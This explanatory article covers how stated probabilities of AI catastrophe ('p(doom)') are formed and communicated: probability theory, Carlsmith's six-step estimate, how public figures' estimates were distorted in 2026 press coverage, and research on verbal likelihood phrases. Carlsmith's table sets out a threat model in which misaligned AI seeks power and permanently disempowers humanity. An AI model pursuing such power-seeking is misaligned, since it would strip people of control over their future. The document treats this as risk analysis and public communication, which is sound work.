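# Communicating probabilities and deep uncertainty about AI catastrophe to the public

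## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe is

A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. Researchers, company heads and commentators have given figures from effectively zero to 99%, and a mass public has been hearing them since September 2026. Many of these people use the term "existential catastrophe", which covers both human extinction and a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

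A stated probability of AI catastrophe is hard to explain to people outside the field because nobody can check it against a count of past cases, and two people who state the same number may have different events in mind. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied how lay people understand such probabilities, and experts disagree about whether to state them in public.

### Counted frequencies and degrees of belief

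If you toss a coin a thousand times, the number of heads divided by a thousand is a measured frequency. On one long-standing view, a probability is only the share of cases in some set in which an event happens. That set is called the reference class, and a percentage has no clear meaning without a known reference class.

In *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (Scientific American, 2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter compares a temperature forecast, which anyone can check with a thermometer, with a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. No instrument measures the 70%, because tomorrow it either rains or it doesn't. But we can test the forecaster over many days by checking whether it rained on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance.

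Neither procedure works for extinction, because AI has never wiped out humanity and nobody would be left to record it if it did. Philosophers discuss such one-off events as the "problem of the single case". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who defined probability through infinite series of trials, held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person. By his standard every p(doom) is meaningless, but so is a surgeon's estimate of one patient's chances. His definition also rules out probability statements about a million people, or any other finite number.

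Choosing a reference class by analogy doesn't settle the probability either. It looks very low if AI is grouped with other new technologies, none of which has ended humanity so far, but a good deal higher if the comparison is with species that met a more capable competitor. The same problem arises even with an ordinary lifespan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man whose chance of reaching 80 differs according to whether one counts him among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors.

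A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes that something will happen. The Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti defined this kind of probability in terms of bets. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise. If you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at £3, your probability for the event is 3%.

This definition can reveal inconsistent beliefs. Someone might pay £10 for a ticket that pays out if AI causes extinction, yet sell for £5 a ticket with the same prize that pays out if AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment. A bookmaker who makes both trades gains £5 and can't lose it, because whenever the first ticket pays out, the second does too. Anyone whose estimates break the rules of probability is open to a guaranteed loss like this. But a person who says 1% and a person who says 80% can both be consistent,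 and philosophers disagree about how closely their estimates should agree given the evidence.

The betting definition is also hard to apply here, because someone who bet on extinction and won could not spend the money. The usual solution is to ask what price a person regards as fair for the bet, whether or not anyone makes it.

De Finetti opened his main book with the claim that "probability does not exist". Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, argues that he was denying only that probability is an objective property of the world. On that reading, the claim doesn't justify dismissing every p(doom) as invented. Spiegelhalter thinks nearly all practical probabilities rest on judgement, but he doesn't think every judgement is equally good. Someone 99.9% certain of being able to fly off a roof, for example, would soon turn out to be a poor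 assessor. Probabilities of extinction can't be corrected this way in time to be useful.

### Chance and ignorance

A percentage can express uncertainty due to chance or to ignorance. Before a coin toss, the result is a matter of chance. Once the coin has landed and someone has covered it, the result is fixed but unknown, and most people still say 50%. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) applies the same distinction to a detector that sometimes gives false alarms. Engineers may not know how often it does so, and testing can improve their knowledge. Even when they know the rate well, whether the detector will give a false alarm today is still a matter of chance.

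A p(doom) combines uncertainty about chance events, such as accidents, elections and who builds what first, with a large part that concerns facts nobody yet knows, above all how hard it is to keep very capable AI under control. Two people can both say 10% for different reasons. One believes that control is probably achievable but sees one chance in ten that it is impossible, in which case disaster is certain. The other is confident that control is achievable but sees one chance in ten that a slip will cause disaster. A decisive research result on whether control is possible could move the first person almost to 0% or to 100%, but would leave the second person's estimate roughly unchanged. A listener can't tell from the figure alone which view the speaker holds. Further study doesn't always reduce the uncertainty, since it can reveal sources of doubt that nobody had considered, as the National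 Academies point out.

### What counts as doom

The event itself varies along four lines.

*Outcome.* Extinction means that every human dies. Disempowerment means that people may live on but permanently lose control of their future. Some speakers also count mass death from which humanity recovers as a catastrophe. In *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus distinguishes extinction from a "catastrophe" that kills 1% or more of the population. He finds extinction hard to imagine happening soon and thinks a catastrophe is much more likely. He roughly estimates that Covid killed 0.1% of the population, so a catastrophe by his definition would be at least about ten times as deadly.

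*Time span.* Marcus takes "soon" to mean roughly the next hundred years. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates the risk by 2070. He chose that date partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the answer. For the same event, a later date can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged.

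Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ in which causes they include. Some people count only catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Others include wars and tyrannies in which AI does exactly what its owners want. A commenter on the online thread *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that defining misalignment narrowly excludes some dangers and so lowers the estimate, which may give readers a false sense of security unless a figure for AI risk in general is given with it.

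A stated probability of AI catastrophe may be unconditional, or it may assume that something else happens first. Marcus distinguishes the probability of doom given superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from the probability of catastrophe given widespread use of AI, and he worries more about the second.

These differences are large enough that one person with settled beliefs could honestly give several answers. Suppose Ana pictures a hundred equally likely futures. In three, misaligned AI kills everyone before 2050, and in one more it does so between 2050 and 2100. In four, misaligned AI takes permanent control before 2100, but people survive under it. In two, human rulers use obedient AI to set up a permanent tyranny. The other ninety contain no permanent disaster.

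A stated probability of AI catastrophe depends on the outcome, cause, period and conditions specified in the question. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 3% chance that misaligned AI will exterminate humanity by 2050, and a 10% chance that AI, in anyone's hands, will cause an existential catastrophe this century. If she is asked for the second probability on the condition that governments do nothing to restrain AI companies, she answers 30%. Out of a hundred equally likely futures, she expects governments to do nothing in twenty, and six of the ten existential catastrophes occur in those twenty. A newspaper that printed all three answers as "p(doom)" would suggest a tenfold disagreement, even though the answers are consistent. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves the rest to rebuild would need a separate estimate, because Ana would have to look for it among the ninety futures without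 an existential catastrophe.

Real collections of estimates have the same weakness. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* puts many people's figures on one scale from 0 to 100%, with a caution that the estimates differ in their conditions, time horizons and definitions of "doom".

### How people arrive at a figure

The most common way to arrive at a probability of AI catastrophe is introspection, in which a person thinks over what they know and names a number, sometimes within seconds. Marcus describes a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area where the ice-breaker was to say your name and your p(doom). The number may draw on years of study or on very little, and listeners can't tell which unless the speaker explains the reasoning.

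Surveys collect many people's introspective estimates and summarise them. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. A single very high answer can pull the mean far above the median. For example, if the answers are 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%.

Survey results depend heavily on who replies. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, to which Field also belonged. Field asked respondents whether they agreed with statements, not for percentages, but surveys that ask for percentages have the same problem, because people who care about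 the subject may be more likely to respond. Results also depend on wording. Earlier surveys had found that forecasts change with the definition of human-level AI, so Field defined it in advance as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

Forecasting tournaments add practice and scoring. Participants give probabilities for many questions, often see one another's reasons, and revise their answers. The organisers combine the answers, often by taking the median. Some tournaments recruit superforecasters, people selected for an unusually accurate record on short-range questions. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. A forecaster who said 70% for rain gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't.

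The scoring gives almost no guidance on forecasts of extinction. If humanity survives to the deadline, a forecaster who said 3% takes a penalty of 0.0009 and one who said 0.1% takes a penalty of 0.000001, so both look nearly perfect even though one rated the danger thirty times higher. If humanity doesn't survive, no one will be left to score the forecasts. A tournament figure for extinction therefore depends on the assumption that skill at questions about the next year or two carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

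The remaining method is to break an argument into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply the estimates. Carlsmith did this with six steps, each of which would have to hold by 2070.

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
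| There are strong incentives to build such AI | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than versions that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
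| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't involve every step. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The method lets a critic see where they disagree with the author. Someone who would change only the 40% in the third row, to 80%, gets about 10% overall and knows which estimate to dispute. But each factor still comes from introspection, and small changes in the factors compound. When Carlsmith entered low and then high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. Katja Grace, a researcher whom Marcus quotes, reached 19% through a lengthy calculation of her own and told her audience not to listen to it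 very much, because she might change it the next day.

The number of steps can also distort the answer. Many people hesitate to put any uncertain claim above 90%. That habit caps the product at 53% for six steps and 35% for ten, whatever the evidence. Carlsmith acknowledged this danger and reworked his argument in three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. The agreement is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't distort his estimate, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent and was by then used to thinking in six steps. He also noted that a short list can hide how many separate things have to happen.

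In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argued that Carlsmith's steps treat the task as avoiding a catastrophe, and that this choice may bias estimates downwards. He said one could equally ask what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. To see how much the choice can matter, suppose a person never goes above 90% on any step. If six things must all go wrong for disaster to happen, their p(doom) can't be higher than about 53%. If six things must all go right for humanity to be safe, it can't be lower than about 47%.

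## How p(doom) figures reached the public

People who argued about AI risk on internet forums used p(doom) as shorthand for years before newspapers noticed it. The programmer Tim Tyler probably used it first, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Researchers picked the term up, and it reached the general press in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and several famous scientists began to warn about where the technology was heading. By then the New York Times was calling it a "morbid new statistic" (Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*).

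In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) sees this as a paradox in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* The statement contained no probability, so anyone who wanted a number had to ask individuals.

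Newspapers were already simplifying such estimates. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI before it launched ChatGPT, published his estimates of about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. The Independent reported in its headline that the "ChatGPT creator" gave a 50% chance of AI ending in "doom".

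### What the best-known figures referred to

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, at first refused to give a number. When an interviewer asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he laughed and said "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent", then added that it was "not inconceivable". The press repeated that last phrase, often without its context. The online post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* reproduces the exchange.

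In a question-and-answer session in June 2024 at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, he said that he put the risk above 50% based on his own reading of the arguments, but at 10–20% after allowing for the views of people who disagreed with him. Only the lower range became widely known. TechSpot reported that he gave 10–20% again in a 2025 interview with the American broadcaster CBS, but for AI eventually taking control away from humans rather than for extinction.

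Hinton has never claimed that the number is very reliable. In August 2026 he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). On 9 September he told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (reported by the economist Tim Harford, 2026, in *The problem with P(doom)*). In the same interview he called 1% silly. He also said he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or fewer, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report of the broadcast.

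Hinton's dismissal of 1% is compatible with his remark about estimates, because someone who doesn't know how to measure a danger has no grounds for confidence that it is tiny. But the same ignorance gives no reason to prefer 10% to 5% or 40%. If he still says about 10% while the period it covers falls from several decades to one, he must think that the danger in any given year has grown several times over.

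Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the news site Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Scribner also credits him with an estimate of 10–25% for "a catastrophic outcome". Neither phrase includes a date or refers specifically to extinction.

Reports of Elon Musk's p(doom) differ. In September 2026, Scribner reported around 20%, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* "as high as 20%", and Shendruk 10–30%. All three accounts leave out when he gave the figure and what period he had in mind.

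Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, told Australia's ABC News in July 2023 that he "got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". His figure includes harm that people do with AI. He partly explained the estimate by giving AI a 50% chance of reaching human-level abilities within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then act against humanity on a large scale. Those two numbers multiply to more than 25%, so something else must have lowered his answer.

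Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun are near opposite ends of the range. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep advanced AI safe. Lists of p(doom) figures usually put him at over 95%. Shendruk prints that figure without a date, time span or condition. But the title of Yudkowsky's best-known book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional. A reader of the list can't tell whether the figure includes his view of how likely people are to build superhuman AI.

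LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, put his p(doom) below 0.01% in April 2024 and said that AI was less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. According to Scribner, his later position is that any figure is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This claim is much weaker, because someone who puts nuclear holocaust at 1% and AI doom at 0.1% can agree with it, even though 0.1% is ten times LeCun's earlier ceiling.

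### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He gave no percentage for the risk, but wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who chose sensible-sounding phrases for the press expressed fear in private.

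The percentage came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's team working on making AI act in line with human goals (alignment science). "Jacob is correct here", he replied. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His own estimate was ">10% within the next decade". He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reproduces both posts and adds that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low.

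Hubinger replied that "we" believe AI could kill everyone, and that he "personally" puts the chance of this at more than 10% within a decade. The belief he attributes to "we" is about what is possible, and has no number or date. Many later reports merged it with his personal estimate.

Other insiders supported Coxon. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years. He added that senior staff were generally the most concerned. His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Fortune (2026) pointed out that Hubinger and Marks both still worked at Anthropic.

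Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Forlini (2026) put the count at more than 150 million by 10 September, and Klainerman later put it at more than 170 million. Hubinger's reply spread largely through the press. CBS News led with it in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, as did the technology site Tom's Hardware in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The Alaskan radio station 650 KENI ran *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026).

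Earlier resignations had drawn far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Leike's post got 6.1 million views. A post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", got about one million.

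Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon had a better argument. He suggests that the warning found a receptive audience because Americans had turned against the data centres that AI companies were building. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible just because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 150 million views are no evidence for or against the 10%. Harford suggests two further causes: the recent AI-powered hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Hubinger's cheerful exclamation mark. None of these explanations has been properly tested, and there was a lot of other AI news that week. On the day Coxon posted, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

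Politicians responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was already convening a briefing for senators. A photograph in KUAR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) shows Hinton addressing it on 16 September. In Britain, the former Treasury minister Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. But a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026).

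### Blunder, marketing or candour

Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public for the first time, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or calculated fear marketing. The writer Cal Newport treated the posts as a threat by the company to kill billions of people.

The argument that the post was a blunder is that no communications department would choose that week for a senior scientist to announce that the company had no plan for its most dangerous product. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the post might complicate the share sale. But the scientist may have meant exactly what the post said, even if it damaged the company.

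According to the marketing interpretation, a company that says its product might end the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is. Coxon told Axios that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation because he had left two months before his shares would have vested. That doesn't apply to Hubinger, who stayed, so the content of the post is better evidence in his case. Talk of danger may make a product sound impressive, but an admission that nobody knows how to control it gives investors a reason to hesitate.

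Candour explains more of the evidence than marketing does. Insiders had been saying similar things for years, with little commercial benefit, and several colleagues who could have kept quiet confirmed the account. Sincere people can still be wrong, though, and critics continued to make a marketing charge that didn't depend on anyone being insincere. On 18 November a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, accusing Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it races to build the systems it warns about. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns to reduce AI risk, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed too. Other signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, who objects to the company's use of the danger even though his own p(doom) is above 90%.

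Forlini had a different complaint, that Coxon's warning left the public anxious without telling anyone what to do.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's requests for comment (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Hubinger's figure kept circulating in its original form, and Harford was still quoting the first post in late October. That month, Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

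### How figures change in retelling

In the September 2026 coverage, the speaker, outcome, period, number and condition were each dropped or changed in at least one retelling. Christiano, for example, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "if that happens then most people could die". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted only "most people could die" from that sentence.

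| Original statement | Retelling | What was lost or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: more than 10% "within the next decade" | Shendruk: more than 10% "by 2030" | At least five years of the period |
| The same | Maxwell: a 10% chance "without proper safeguards" | "More than"; a condition that Hubinger's post did not contain appeared |
| The same | 650 KENI, headline: AI could kill all humans "soon" | The number and the period |
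| The same | The Information: "his company believes" AI could kill all humans within a decade | The number; a personal estimate became the company's |
| The same | Scribner: researchers acknowledged a "non-zero chance" | The size of the number |
| The same | 凤凰网: Coxon gave the figure | The speaker |
| Coxon: AI "could kill us all" by the end of the decade | Huamani: AI "could threaten human life" by then | The outcome, everyone's death |
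| Amodei: 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Axios: the same words, in a list supporting Hubinger's extinction odds | The difference between a very bad outcome and extinction |
| Christiano: most people could die if superintelligence escapes control | Semafor: "Most people could die", under a headline about extinction | The condition; "most people" became everyone |

Shendruk's slip is the most striking because she quotes Hubinger correctly a few lines earlier, in an article that attacks p(doom) figures as baseless. She probably confused his "next decade" with Coxon's "end of the decade", a natural mistake when two posts circulate together. If the danger were spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk by September 2036 would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030, so her version more than doubled his forecast.

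Putting an estimate in a list can change what it appears to mean, as happened with Amodei's. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and then gives Amodei's 10–25% in a table under that heading. The table has columns only for name, job and percentage, so it leaves out Amodei's phrase "really, really badly". Axios likewise presents Hinton's 10–20% as a chance of extinction, though on CBS he had given it as the chance of a loss of control. Lichtenberg puts Hinton's range in the same sentence as his 2023 interview about leaving Google, which makes an estimate he was still giving in 2026 look three years old.

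Even careful headlines altered the claim. Hubinger had said that AI could kill all humans, and separately that he put the chance of it happening at more than 10%. CBS News and Tom's Hardware both combined these into a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans". Read literally, that means a more than 10% chance that AI will be capable of killing everyone, a much milder forecast than Hubinger's. Few people will interpret it that way.

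The audience figures changed in a similar way. X counts views, and one person can add several by scrolling past the same post repeatedly. But Huamani wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people, and Lichtenberg reported the views as "over 100 million accounts".

Some errors, like "by 2030" and "soon", made the news more frightening. Others made it less so. "Non-zero chance" and "threaten human life" were weaker than the originals, and Maxwell's added condition made the danger sound avoidable. Lack of space was not always to blame, since Tom's Hardware fitted the number, the outcome, the ten-year period and the speaker's job into one headline. Underneath, it added that the odds were slightly lower than those of the New York Jets reaching the American football playoffs.

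## Likelihood in words and likelihood in numbers

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies told their government that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board that had approved the phrase, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds it meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was shaken, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

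Kent then asked the other board members the same question. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. They had all worked on the sentence and agreed to it without noticing that they disagreed about whether an attack was more likely than not. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate in five months, and Kent began to wonder whether they had really agreed on the others.

### Scales that give words a fixed meaning

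Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to settle what such phrases meant. They first assigned odds to each of eleven phrases, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. Then they started from the numbers and made five bands: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled that it must never take an adjective, which made "serious possibility" a mistake.

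Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that the chart gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers would still read for the general feel of a sentence, however the writer had defined the terms. Kent admitted this was true and gave up on getting the chart adopted. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a CIA survey that found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

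The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research, adopted a fixed scale. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the common rules that IPCC authors are instructed to follow. The table below gives the seven main phrases and their bands, as they appear in the IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers*. Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%), and they use a separate scale for their confidence in a finding.

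In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the IPCC's likelihood phrases as intended. They recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois, about 60% of them students, and showed them 13 sentences based on the 2007 climate report. For each sentence, the volunteers moved a slider to the probability they thought the authors had in mind, and also marked the lowest and highest values that could have been meant. One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's table at any time. The remaining two groups saw a numerical range beside the phrase in every sentence. One was shown the IPCC's full range, and the other a narrower range within it.

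| Phrase | IPCC band | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | not tested | not tested |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | not tested | not tested |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | not tested | not tested |

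Readers interpreted the phrases as closer to the middle of the scale than they were meant to be. A quarter of them thought "very likely" meant less than 70%, and when the sentence didn't include a range, the median reader didn't distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Some of this shift is inevitable, because someone guessing at a phrase that means 95% has more room to err below it than above, but a few wild guesses couldn't move a median from under 10% to 33%. Awkward wording doesn't explain much of the shift either. Some sentences contained double negatives, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not" become more frequent, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

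The clickable table helped only a little. Excluding the phrase "more likely than not", 6% of volunteers' ranges fell wholly inside the IPCC's bands without the table and 14% with it. Printing the range in the sentence worked better. It cut the share of best estimates outside the bands from 53% to 41%, though in most of the remaining cases the reader had just read the band's limits.

A much larger study in 2014 found the same pattern outside Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the study, in which almost 11,000 people, in 25 samples and 17 languages, each judged eight IPCC sentences. Half of the design followed the IPCC's practice of using phrases in the text and defining them in a separate table, and the other half printed the numerical range next to each phrase. In every sample, people interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than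 the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that most participants read a "very likely" increase in heat waves as a chance of around 70%. Printing the range next to the phrase brought people's interpretations closer to the IPCC's ranges and made them more similar across languages. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a 2022 review by Dhami and Mandel, reports that adding numbers in brackets raised agreement with the IPCC's scale from 28% to 54%.

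Part of the problem is where the IPCC set the bands, the numerical ranges assigned to each phrase. Budescu and other colleagues derived new bands from what Americans said they meant by the phrases in daily life, then checked them against the answers of British and Australian readers. About 40% of readings fitted the new bands, compared with 26% for the official ones. Budescu recommended changing the bands and always printing a range with the phrase. The IPCC's 2021 summary, drafted by Allan, Arias and colleagues, still used "very likely" and "extremely likely" without numbers beside them and defined them only in a note.

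### Phrases that point towards an event or away from it

Even if everyone attached the same number to a phrase, the choice of phrase would still matter. In the 1990s the Norwegian psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed that phrases for likelihood have a direction. "There is a small chance of a flood" directs attention to the possibility that it will happen, and "a flood is unlikely" to the possibility that it won't. People asked to complete the sentence "There is a chance of flood, because" tend to mention heavy rain, while people asked to complete "It is unlikely there will be a flood, because" tend to mention a dry year.

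*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments that measured how strong the effect is. In one, 481 British residents saw either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility" and were asked what probability the phrase conveyed. "Unlikely" conveyed a higher probability on average, 24% compared with 19% for "a small possibility". Yet 97% of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who saw "a small possibility".

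"Unlikely" also made the forecast look less well founded. The same people saw a graph of how many climate models predicted each amount of sea-level rise, then completed a sentence about what was either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". Most of the "unlikely" group picked an amount that no model had predicted, compared with only about one in ten of the other group. They were also more likely to think that a scientist who used the word was disagreeing with colleagues. This makes sense because people tend to describe a 30% chance as "unlikely" when someone has just said 50%, and as "a chance" when someone has just said 10%.

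Numerical probabilities direct attention towards an event happening, as the positive phrases do. In another experiment, 802 people read a forecast, attributed to the IPCC, about global warming of 3 °C. When asked where the forecast directed their attention, 34% of those who read "unlikely" said towards the warming happening, compared with 75% of those who read "a small probability" and 79% of those who read "a 10–33% probability".

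It is less clear that direction changes what people do. In that experiment the wording made no reliable difference to how concerned people felt, although in the next one, with 873 people, "a small probability" produced more concern than "unlikely". Juanchich and colleagues also cite a computer game in which players told that a landslide was "unlikely" were less likely to evacuate than players told it had "a small probability". But Dhami and Mandel note that positive phrases also lead people to take more precautions against disasters that never come.

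### "Could kill everyone", "non-negligible risk" and "10%"

These findings come from forecasts of floods and warming, so applying them to human extinction takes some guesswork. "AI could kill everyone" has a positive direction but gives no odds. Kent accepted "could" as a synonym for his bare "possible", but noted that it can also state a capability. "The Soviets could develop such a radar" may be true even when there is no evidence that they are developing one. He hoped that a bare "possible" would prompt readers to make contingency plans, but feared it would fail with readers who had been told of too many trivial possibilities. Someone who hears every week that AI could cure cancer, take their job and kill everyone has good reason to stop paying attention to the word "could".

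"Non-negligible risk" conveys the speaker's attitude but almost nothing about the size of the risk. It means the chance is too large to ignore, and that threshold depends on what is at stake. If everyone could die, one person might refuse to ignore a chance of one in a million, while another might start to worry only at one in a hundred. Both could use the phrase, and so could someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not. The phrase probably directs attention towards the danger, because it implies that the risk shouldn't be dismissed.

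Official vocabularies would describe a 10% chance in words that obscure its size. On the IPCC's scale it is "unlikely" and just qualifies as "very unlikely". On Kent's chart it falls within "almost certainly not", which covers 2–12%. A scientific panel that applied the IPCC's scale to an estimate like Evan Hubinger's, of a little over 10% within a decade, would announce that AI was unlikely to kill everyone by 2036. That would be accurate, but it would lead most readers to think of reasons not to worry. Kent saw this problem in his own chart, and wrote that a 30% chance of an important event was "highly significant" but that calling it "improbable" would sound far more negative than the writer meant.

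### The 2023 statement

The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on extinction risk gives no likelihood, either in words or in numbers. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

Leaving out the odds made it possible to collect hundreds of signatures. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei all signed, though their public estimates range from 10% to over 50% and refer to different outcomes. To sign a sentence with a number, they would have had to agree on the event, the period and how much weight to give other people's opinions. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign the actual statement alongside someone who put it at 90%, because both might think the risk deserved priority. Budescu and colleagues count this among the advantages of words in climate reports, where authors who disagree can accept the same vague phrase.

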